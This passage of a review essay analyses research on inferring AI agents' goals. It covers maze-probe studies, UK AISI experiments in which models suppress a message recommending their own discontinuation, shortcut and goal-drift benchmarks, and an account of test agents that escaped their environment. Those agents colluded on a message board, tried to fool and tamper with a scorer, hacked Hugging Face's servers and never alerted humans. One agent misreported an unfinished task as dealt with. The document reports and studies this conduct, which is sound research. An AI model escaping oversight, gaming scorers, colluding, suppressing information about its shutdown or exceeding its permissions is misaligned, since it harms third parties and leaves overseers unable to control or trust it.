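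| Grids | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 by 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Density 0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | No wrong moves |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
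| Density 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| Density 1 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

On average across the five grid sizes, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness, especially in small and medium grids with few walls.

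Some of these matches must be luck. In a maze without loops, only one of the four moves from any square is right, so a map unrelated to the agent's beliefs would still match a wrong move about a quarter of the time. The 37.4 per cent at density 1 is not far above that. Many mistakes in such mazes may be failures to work out the route, rather than results of a wrong goal or a wrong belief. On open ground, two moves are often right, so luck could produce matches up to about half the time, well below the observed 88.4 per cent.

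A more serious difficulty is that the real grid predicts the agent's moves better than the decoded map does in ten of the eleven rows of the table. The decoded map accounts for many wrong moves, but it also makes many right moves look wrong. Arghal and colleagues report that in 7 by 7 grids, 86.6 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. Together with the table, this implies that about 9 moves in 100 were right only on the real grid and about 1 in 100 only on the decoded map. In 15 by 15 grids, both figures were about 13 in 100.

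So a forecaster who had to choose one map in advance would do better with the real map in small grids, and about equally well with either map in the largest. Using the decoded map only when the agent makes a mistake unfairly favours the belief explanation.

Arghal and colleagues reply that using a single best guess for each position discards the uncertainty in the blurred map. When they allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of the agent's moves. But this would happen with almost any map, because each extra position adds another way for a move to count as right. They acknowledge that a simple version of this method is rather loose and does not predict a single move.

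### What changes when the model reasons

The model writes out reasoning before it moves. When the researchers trained probes on the activity just after this reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. The probes located the agent in 55 per cent of cases instead of 85, and the goal in 56 per cent instead of 83, but they identified walls as accurately as before.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right in 54 per cent of runs when it used activity from after the agent's reasoning, and in 40 per cent when it used activity from before. But it got all of the first four moves right less often after reasoning (9 per cent) than before (13 per cent). Random guessing would get all four right in only 0.4 per cent of runs.

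Arghal and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that reasoning moves the model from a broad picture of the grid towards its next action. The drop may have a more mundane cause. The probe reads only a few tokens, and by then the reasoning text will usually contain the chosen move, so those tokens no longer need to encode the map. The model can still access the grid in its prompt.

That also affects the comparison of moves with maps, since the decoded maps came from before the reasoning. If the model started with an imprecise map and corrected it while reasoning, its moves would fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map, as they mostly did.

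### Does the agent use the map?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, warns that a probe may find information that the model's later layers do not use, and that a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. Testing the maze probe on new grids makes noise a less likely explanation for its results, but it doesn't show that the agent uses the map.

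A probe can read information from a model even when changing that information has no detectable effect on the model's answers. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied language models of six sizes at eight points in their training. A probe could read the relevant information almost perfectly in all 48 combinations, but in 43 of them, pushing the model's activity in the direction that the probe read made no detectable difference to its answers.

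Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that reads whether a model will answer "true" or "false". Only about 12 per cent of the features the probe relied on most were also among those that most affected the answer. Removing features from this overlap changed up to 27 per cent of answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent.

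A model can also have the right information and still give a wrong answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer in 74 per cent of the cases where the model answered wrongly. An agent in a maze might have a good map and misuse it, in which case its mistakes would not be due to a false belief.

Arghal and colleagues tested directly whether the agent uses the map that the probe found. They made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was right in both. Then they copied activity from a run on one grid into a run on the other. If the copied activity contained the map that guides the agent, the agent should have made a move that suited the grid the activity came from. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens where the probe had found the map,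 but copying all layers at once always did.

The researchers suggest that the model spreads the information over many layers, so that a probe can read it in one layer but changing it there has no effect. That is possible, and the negative result does not show that the agent lacks a map. But replacing every layer comes close to giving the model the other grid, so the positive result is little evidence about the decoded map in particular. They leave the causal link for future work.

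A stronger test has been run on a model that plays the board game Othello. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how researchers changed the model's internal activity so that a probe decoded a white piece where it had decoded a black one. The model then made moves that suited the altered board. The equivalent here would be to shift the goal on the decoded map by a few squares and see whether the agent heads for the new place.

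Even that would only establish a belief. The probe's "goal" label refers to the square marked G, and an agent could have an accurate belief about where that square is without trying to reach it. Chalmers notes that training a probe requires knowing the truth about what it is meant to detect. Researchers know where G is because they made the grid, but they have no independent record of the agent's goals, so it isn't obvious how to build a probe for them. The evidence for the goal in this study therefore still comes from the agent's behaviour, and the map helps researchers interpret its mistakes.

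### Other mazes and other models

The study covers one fairly small model, set to a low level of reasoning because at higher levels it did not finish on the large, dense grids. The agent could also see the whole grid. When the researchers hid each square until the agent came close to it, the agent walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and moved towards dead ends. The researchers left these partly hidden grids out because they could not tell whether the agent lacked ability or goal-directedness.

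Performance also depends on how the maze is written. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four other models mazes as small as 5 by 5. Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86 per cent of these when the prompt listed which squares were connected, but only 34 per cent when it showed the same kind of maze as a grid of symbols. Claude-Haiku-4.5 solved none of the listed mazes without an instruction to reason step by step, and 78 per cent with one. Neither change altered the goal, so these failures can't be evidence that the models had a different goal.

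Arghal and colleagues present the grid as a controlled first case and say the method needs testing on other models and in more realistic settings. Coding agents will be harder to study this way. To read whether an agent believes that someone is keeping a hidden copy of the tests, researchers would first need many examples in which they already knew what it believed. In the maze, they could use the true grid as a stand-in for the agent's beliefs because the agent saw all of it, but a coding agent often has to guess about things it cannot see.

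## Changing instructions and surroundings: the UK AI Security Institute's experiments

Researchers who cannot read an agent's beliefs can still change its surroundings and count how often its behaviour changes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did this in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), using 628,653 runs of 23 language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

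The institute's researchers put the models in 11 simulated office jobs, each with an opportunity to do something the operators would not want. In one job, the model selects workplace messages for a chief executive, one of which recommends discontinuing the model. If the model suppresses that message, the researchers call it "unsanctioned behaviour". They avoided the word "misaligned" because it suggests that a model's values differ from people's, and many of the cases had other plausible explanations.

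In each job they varied up to twelve features of the situation, which they called factors:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the model a goal | Instructions to avoid actions people would not want |
| Whether the company's aims conflict with that goal | Instructions to act alone or to consult people |
| Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
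| Whether someone will review its actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | The date of the scenario |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | The name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

The strategic factors come from the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with almost any goal have reason to stay in operation and gather resources. If a model behaves as the theory predicts, these factors should affect its behaviour because they change what it stands to gain or lose. The non-strategic factors are included for comparison.

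### Measuring the effects

For each run, a program set every factor at random, independently of the others. The researchers then fitted a formula, called a logistic regression, that predicts how likely the unsanctioned behaviour is:

odds = e<sup>b + c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>12</sub></sup>

Here b sets the starting rate for a particular model in a particular job, and each c is the effect of one factor. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a rate of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. A factor that doubles those odds to 1 to 2 raises the rate to 33 per cent. The researchers preferred odds to percentage points because a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50 to 54.

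To compare the two groups of factors, they fitted the formula four times: with no factors, with only the strategic ones, with only the non-strategic ones, and with all twelve. Each fit has a log-likelihood, which is higher when the formula makes the recorded behaviour more probable. Suppose the four log-likelihoods are, in that order, −1,000, −940, −950 and −900. Adding the strategic factors to the formula with no factors raises the log-likelihood by 60. Adding them to the formula with the non-strategic factors raises it by 50. The average gain is 55, and adding all twelve factors gains 100, so the strategic share is 55 per cent.

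The measured share was slightly over half overall, and between 30 and 70 per cent for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

UK AISI's summary for general readers, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, describes this as roughly half of all changes in behaviour, but it is half of what the formula could explain. Järviniemi and colleagues checked a few combinations of model and job. Even a fuller formula, with extra factors for each job, accounted for only about half of the variation that any formula could have predicted from the settings. The twelve factors alone often accounted for much less.

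The scenarios were also far from typical. The researchers usually saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions, so they revised the scenarios until some appeared. This can create false effects. If someone adjusts a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, removing the threat will probably reduce the misbehaviour even if the threat was irrelevant, because the adjustments suited that exact version. To limit this problem, the researchers tested their revisions on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

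### What each account predicts

As with the coding agent, a model with a fixed objective would respond only to what affects its chances of achieving it, while a situated purpose can change with wording and incidental detail. If the strategic factors tested the first account and the non-strategic factors tested the second, an even split would favour neither.

But the two groups do not match the two accounts. The researchers created a goal conflict by adding several long messages about a change in company strategy, and a situated purpose could form around those messages. An instruction not to do anything the user would dislike is on the non-strategic list, yet a model whose objective is to satisfy its user should respond strongly to it.

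The factors on which the accounts disagree are more informative. One is whether the unsanctioned action would work. In some runs, the model could withhold a message, but its user was due to meet the recipient later that day. Withholding the message is pointless if the model's objective is to keep the information from getting through. This factor had only small effects, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that consequences were not strongly driving the behaviour. They add that the models may not have noticed whether the action would work, because the clues were subtler than the threats and conflicts.

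The published counts for the chief executive's messages support the researchers' interpretation. This job had three versions, in which the message recommended discontinuing the model, cancelling improvements to it, or cancelling its wider rollout. The models suppressed the message in 5.6, 5.1 and 5.0 per cent of runs respectively. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 22 or 23 per cent of runs in each version, and GPT-5 never did. If a model's main purpose were to stay in operation, it should have suppressed the first message much more often than the other two.

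Other results count against the idea that an agent's purpose shifts with every detail. Rephrasing the user's request made practically no difference, renaming the reasoning tag made very little, and changing the date had no consistent effect. Irrelevant material affected some models, making unsanctioned behaviour more common in Anthropic's and less common in Meta's.

So the models responded too little to consequences for objectives alone to explain their behaviour, and too little to incidental detail for situated purposes alone to explain it. They responded most to what the instructions told them to do. Giving a model a goal, or making the company's aims conflict with that goal, multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. When either change had a clear effect on a single model in a single job, the effect was in the expected direction 92 per cent of the time. Telling models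 to avoid unwanted actions, or to consult people, also had large effects.

The effect of conflict has a less worrying explanation in at least one job, where a user asks the model to email a colleague and object to a purchase of computer chips. The newest Claude models almost always sent the email when goals didn't conflict, but when they did, the models often asked the user to confirm first. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at length about an instruction to protect the company's interests, which seemed to clash with the user's request. Asking was reasonable, but it is unsanctioned under the researchers' definition. When they left out the four jobs with the most doubtful definitions, the effects of goals and conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models, and so did the strategic share.

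### Why the division matters

Järviniemi and colleagues say that their division is a judgement call and that they cannot define "strategic" unambiguously. UK AISI adds that a different choice of factors might have produced a different split. The figure of one half is therefore hard to use as evidence for either account. The researchers could have raised the strategic share by replacing the instruction to consult people with another trivial detail like the date, even if every model behaved the same way.

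The deeper problem is that a factor is strategic only relative to an objective. A human reviewer is a strategic factor for a model that wants to avoid being caught, but hardly matters to one that wants to do what its user would approve of. For the second model, the instruction to consult people is strategic. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that classifying the factors properly requires a model of how the AI makes decisions, which they do not have. They therefore say that their work gives no direct evidence on whether models scheme or pursue instrumental goals. The institute goes further in its summary, saying that the results support the view that earlier examples of such behaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment.

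Someone who thinks an objective explains the agent's behaviour could still use the data. They would first name the objective, then work out which of the twelve factors affect it and predict the size of each effect in a new job. Nobody has done this for the institute's scenarios.

### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that do not

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested more directly whether agents respond to consequences. They built seven tasks in which an agent works at a command line with realistic files and tools. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that nobody asks the agent to take. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can either cut usage and request an extension or take another team's credits without the finance department's approval.

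They followed design principles from Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, who point out that many motives can lead to the same action. Each task therefore came in eight versions, most of them differing from another version in one respect. Ten models attempted every version of every task three times, for 1,680 runs in all. They took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent:

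| Version | Shortcut | Runs in which agents took it, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | 4 |
| Someone is watching | Forbidden | 6 |
| Unclear rules | Vague policy | 14 |
| Success is critical | Forbidden | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential stakes | Forbidden | 3 |
| Permission given | Allowed | 17 |
| Permission given, but the shortcut is useless | Allowed | 1 |
| Official procedure blocked | Forbidden | 37 |

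Agents nearly stopped taking the shortcut once it no longer helped. Consequences therefore had a clearer effect here than in the institute's experiments, perhaps because the agents could see the results of their actions in the files and tools. But this doesn't favour a fixed objective, because an agent that had formed the purpose of finishing the task only a minute before would also ignore a useless shortcut.

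The results of the blocked version count more strongly against the simplest objective, finishing the task. The official procedure could not succeed, so an agent that cared only about finishing should have taken the shortcut in nearly all 210 runs. Agents took it in 37, although in some of the other runs they may not have found it. In one pair of runs, a shortfall of 500 credits remained after the agents had tried everything they were allowed to do. GLM-5.1 then transferred the credits and reported the problem as dealt with, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

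Urgent language made no difference, which counts against the idea that agents' purposes follow the most dramatic words in the prompt. It also counts against an objective that weighs success against obeying the rules, because urgency should have raised the value of success and changed some decisions. But with only 4 cases in the baseline, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used three language models, including one of the ten tested, to review the 86 records. The review found that three cases were probably scoring errors. In 74 of the remaining 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

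The researchers then ran a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. With the official procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules cut this to 4 of 18, as did letting the agent file a report that counted as completing the task.

An agent that only wants to complete the task should respond to the second change, because it creates a permitted way to succeed. It should not respond to the first, the reminder, which leaves the shortcut just as effective and the official procedure still blocked. But the reminder worked equally well, which suggests either that the agents also cared about the rules and had given them too little weight, or that the reminder changed what they were trying to do. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their benchmark records behaviour,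 not goals.

### Whether an assigned goal lasts

These tasks were short, so they do not show whether an agent keeps its goal over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simulated investment fund in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

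They measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If the agent put 80 per cent of its available budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the drift was 0.2. The study covered four models from 2024, with 20 runs per condition. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling agents that this was their only goal and that they should ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every case.

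So the assigned goal, treated as a fixed objective, predicted these agents' investments badly unless the instructions ruled out everything else. Some of the drift may have come from a reasonable reading of the instructions, since a fund manager told to maximise profit might still think emissions matter.

In another test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its goal of cutting emissions, and then switch back. Most models did worse the longer they had pursued profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but after the longest profit phase, with pressure added, it often failed to sell the ones it already held.

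Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by changing what was in the prompt:

- They replaced the whole profit phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was much lower for nearly all the models, so the distance from the original instruction was not the main cause.
- They kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with meaningless text. Drift grew with the number of such replies.
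- They deleted the history but left the agent holding the same shares. Drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase.

The researchers conclude that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, but only tentatively, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Such copying would be closer to the dung beetle's routine than to a new purpose. But when the researchers asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, those that had drifted more were more likely to name the competing goal or a mixture of the two. This suggests a change of purpose, though an agent could also have worked out its answer from the record of its trades.

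Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. But when the newer models took over partway through a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued the drift. GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. GPT-5 mini did too, but only when the instructions made clear that the budget included shares the fund already held, so part of its apparent drift had been a misunderstanding.

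Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the instructions after 15 quarters and left the rest of the history in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, so the record of its own actions influenced it more than the current instruction did. A version of the same model that reasons before answering switched to the new goal. The researchers also replaced the investment fund with a hospital queue, where the agent had fewer choices to make. Most of the new models recovered there after taking over a run that had drifted, but when they handled the whole run themselves, some of them drifted more than they had in the fund.

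Agents may drift more readily towards some goals than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve programming requests in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. The code included comments in favour of the other value. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. When the values were swapped, it hardly ever broke the rule.

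Some of the comments looked like official notices, so an agent might have concluded that the company had changed its policy, which would be a change in its beliefs and not its purpose. But then comments against security should have had a similar effect, unless the agent found them less believable. Saebo and colleagues think that models hold some values, such as security and privacy, more strongly than others. A stable ranking of values would explain which way GPT-5 mini drifted, but it drifted only as it read more of the comments, so to predict when it would break the rule, we would also need to know what was in the files. The ranking also differs between models. Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule that protected privacy when comments argued for more useful data, while GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did.

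## The attack on Hugging Face: what the agents were trying to do

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them a hacking test, but Hugging Face was not one of the targets. Hugging Face blamed an autonomous system of AI agents in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, but did not know whose system it was. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

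Two long accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions and written reasoning between 7 and 13 July.

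### The test and its missing judge

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. In each task, an agent gets a program, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. To prove the attack works, the agent must submit a "flag", a secret string that it should be able to read only by running code without permission.

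To pass in Wang and colleagues' design, an agent must submit the correct flag and must have used the intended flaw to get it. A second AI agent, the judge, reads the record of the run to check whether the first agent took a shortcut. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI did not run the judge, so any agent that submitted the correct flag would have passed. But the agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they used anything else.

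Many of the tasks were probably impossible, because not every flaw can be turned into an attack. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs have flaws that can't be used this way. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, though some of these may just be very hard.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and some agents had large enough budgets to work for days.

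### From a message board to an attack

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But the agents all installed software through the same server, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

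According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents took less than four hours to find a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. They believed the judge would reject a flag obtained this way, so they spent the following days looking for a way past the judge. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, interfere with the scoring and alter the records of their own actions.

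On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it found a way to read private files on the company's servers. Other agents copied the method, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

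### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues could not read the whole message board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and often millions of tokens, in six days. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading and sorting, and all the counts of motives for the agents in the transcripts depend on that work. The agents doing the reading made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious action without making clear that it was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that it misled them.

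An agent's written reasoning would be uncertain evidence of why it acted, even if readers always understood it correctly. An agent may write that it is attacking a server because its task is impossible, when it would have attacked the server anyway. Suchman makes a similar point about people, who use plans to account for their actions afterwards.

The transcripts also cover only agents that used the board or took part in the attack, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so they do not show what agents with equally hopeless tasks did if they never found the board. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt, so outsiders cannot check its exact wording.

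### Three predictions

The agents might have been maximising the score that OpenAI's scorer really gave, or the score they believed it gave. Or they might have formed their purposes during the test, from the message board, the tools and a paper they had read. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

| Situation | Maximising the real score | Maximising the believed score | Situated purpose |
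|---|---|---|---|
| An agent can produce the correct flag | Submits it | Looks for a way past the judge | Does whatever the paper and the board make seem necessary |
| Another agent posts a way into Hugging Face | Ignores it | Joins if this might help it to pass | Joins because the other agents are doing so |
| Other agents want a volunteer for an experiment that may end its run | Refuses | Refuses, unless its own score is already lost | Often agrees |
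| The attack reveals nothing about the scorer | Has already passed and left | Loses interest | Loses interest when the other agents do |

The predictions in the last column are vaguer than the others, so they are easier to satisfy and deserve less credit when they come true.

### The flag they could have submitted

The real score was a poor predictor of the agents' behaviour. They could have passed on the first night, but hundreds of them worked for days to deceive a judge that did not exist. They warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, and some agents carefully avoided it, even though this string would have earned them a pass. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the flag before carrying out a proper attack, because they thought the judge would search each record for the flag's first appearance and disqualify such an agent.

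The agents could still have had the expected goal, a high score, and a mistaken world model, like Levine's pizza drone. It was reasonable for them to believe in a judge, because they had read Wang and colleagues' paper, which describes the judge, and their instructions said that anyone who took a shortcut would fail.

Waiting could also make sense for an agent that was unsure whether a judge would read its record. Suppose it thought the chance of this was 90 per cent, so that it would have a 10 per cent chance of passing if it submitted the flag immediately. If it thought a few days of research would raise its chance of passing to 30 per cent, it should do the research first and submit the flag when its budget was nearly gone. At that point, an agent maximising the score it believed it would get would act the same way as one that knew the real rules. Wijk and colleagues did not closely examine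 what the agents submitted at the end, and many of the most important agents probably never got that far.

The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about how they planned to cheat. This does not fit the believed score so well, because the judge in Wang and colleagues' design receives the full record of the run. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. A forecaster who knew only that the agents wanted to satisfy Wang and colleagues' judge would have expected them to be more careful.

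### Looking for answers or for the scorer

OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main aim of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. They had GPT-5.6 Sol look for the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
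| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the program labelled about 60 per cent of agents as motivated by the scorer and about 30 per cent as motivated by solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail and consider the two motives hard to separate. For example, an agent might want the record of another agent's attempt because it could show how that attempt was scored.

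The circumstances support their interpretation more clearly than the labels do. The agents could already produce any flag, so stealing flags would have gained them nothing. A genuine solution would have satisfied the judge, but many agents were confident that their tasks had none. According to OpenAI, unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

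Either information about the scorer or a solution would help an agent maximise the score it believed in. Both motives are therefore consistent with maximising that score but not the real one, so the dispute about motives matters less for choosing between explanations than it first appears.

### Why so many joined

Before the break-in, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in activity directed at Hugging Face. After an agent confirmed that it could read files on the company's servers, the share rose to over 90 per cent within hours. Agents dropped other projects to join the attack, and those that discovered the board during the attack joined in almost at once.

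This is what we would expect if the agents took their purposes from the board. But a maximiser would also have changed course if breaking into a company that might hold information about the scorer looked like a better way to pass. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know whether the agents had reason to think the attack would help them.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often had no clear idea of how attacking Hugging Face would help with their own task. Many had only a broad hope of finding something interesting to share. Some thought, for reasons the investigators could not discover, that part of the scorer or the programs they were supposed to attack might be running on Hugging Face's servers. Agents often took up a job already in progress on the board without much thought about whether it would help with their task. An agent maximising its believed score might still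 gamble on a remote possibility, especially if it had a large budget and an impossible task. But the size and speed of the change in behaviour are easier to explain if agents treated the others' activity as a reason in itself to join.

Some agents gave this reason themselves. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often knew their behaviour was unintended, although they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. They found no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

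So the agents had not simply misunderstood what OpenAI wanted. What they did also counts against any situated explanation that gives most weight to the instructions, which clearly ruled it out. If the situation shaped their purposes, the board and the impossible task must have mattered more. A maximiser of the believed score, by contrast, would treat the limits of its task as important only if breaking them could lose it points.

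A few agents held back for other reasons. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another continued the attack but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The third agent complied with this objection, even though it was using a hacked machine at the time, contrary to OpenAI's instructions.

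No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it, and some of those decided that reporting was not their job.

### Risking their own task

Some agents were willing to risk their own score for others, which is the hardest behaviour to explain by that score. Some experiments on the test system could crash an agent's run or destroy its only chance of completing its task. Coordinators recruited volunteers for these experiments, usually agents with little budget left, and sometimes put a lot of pressure on them. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

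The believed score can plausibly explain why many agents volunteered, since they thought they were already poisoned and had little or nothing to lose. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment until other agents persuaded it. It reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A recruiter used the same argument on another agent, telling that agent it was poisoned and that the results could save hundreds of others.

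The reply explains why these agents did not refuse, but not why they agreed. If an agent will score zero whatever it does, volunteering, refusing and doing nothing are equally good, like the two moves for the mouse with cheese on both sides. Something other than the score must have led them to agree, and in their reasoning the agents often mention helping their peers. A score of zero was also not always certain, since other agents were still looking for ways to undo the disqualification.

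Other agents helped when they could no longer benefit. Some set up experiments that would send information about the scoring to the board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. If an experiment had malfunctioned, it could have made the agent that set it up fail. One agent went ahead after observing that the results would be useful to the others but not to itself.

Perhaps the agents were maximising the number of agents that would pass. This objective is short, and it would explain why some agents volunteered, why they shared discoveries freely and why none took from the group without contributing. The agent under pressure from the recruiter seems to have reasoned this way. It was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but it weighed its own loss against the benefit to many others and decided to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went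 ahead.

But a group score does not explain all of the agents' behaviour. They still tended to prefer work that helped with their own tasks. The agent that first proposed the experiments on scoring cancelled its own experiment a few minutes before submitting. It estimated that the trick it was testing had less than a 5 per cent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of ruining its submission. An agent protecting its own score should reason this way, but cancelling the experiment left the group without the result.

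The group score would also have been hard to identify as a goal beforehand, because OpenAI scored each agent separately and the agents were not supposed to know about one another. If they did care about the total, they applied that concern to a group they had just discovered. The volunteers are therefore the best evidence in the incident for a purpose that formed during the task.

### When the attack turned up nothing useful

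The board's main coordinator joined the attack partly because it hoped Hugging Face's servers were connected to the programs the agents had to hack. It asked other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest. Activity on the board related to Hugging Face also fell sharply on 12 July, and by the next day the remaining agents had turned back to OpenAI's own software server.

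The agents lost interest in breaking into Hugging Face when it produced nothing useful, which suggests they weren't doing it for its own sake or out of habit. Similarly, the agents in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests almost never took a shortcut that would not help. But we would expect this loss of interest whether the agents were pursuing the believed score or a situated purpose, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

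Even this evidence is weak, because many agents stopped running early on 12 July. The program that Wijk and colleagues used identified 11 agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all of them had stopped by then. The board's main coordinator also stopped soon after it appeared to lose interest, so it may just have run out of budget.

### What the agents brought with them

OpenAI reviewed the internal model's training and found that the model had earned reward for similar behaviour before July. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. This kind of probing became more common during one training run.

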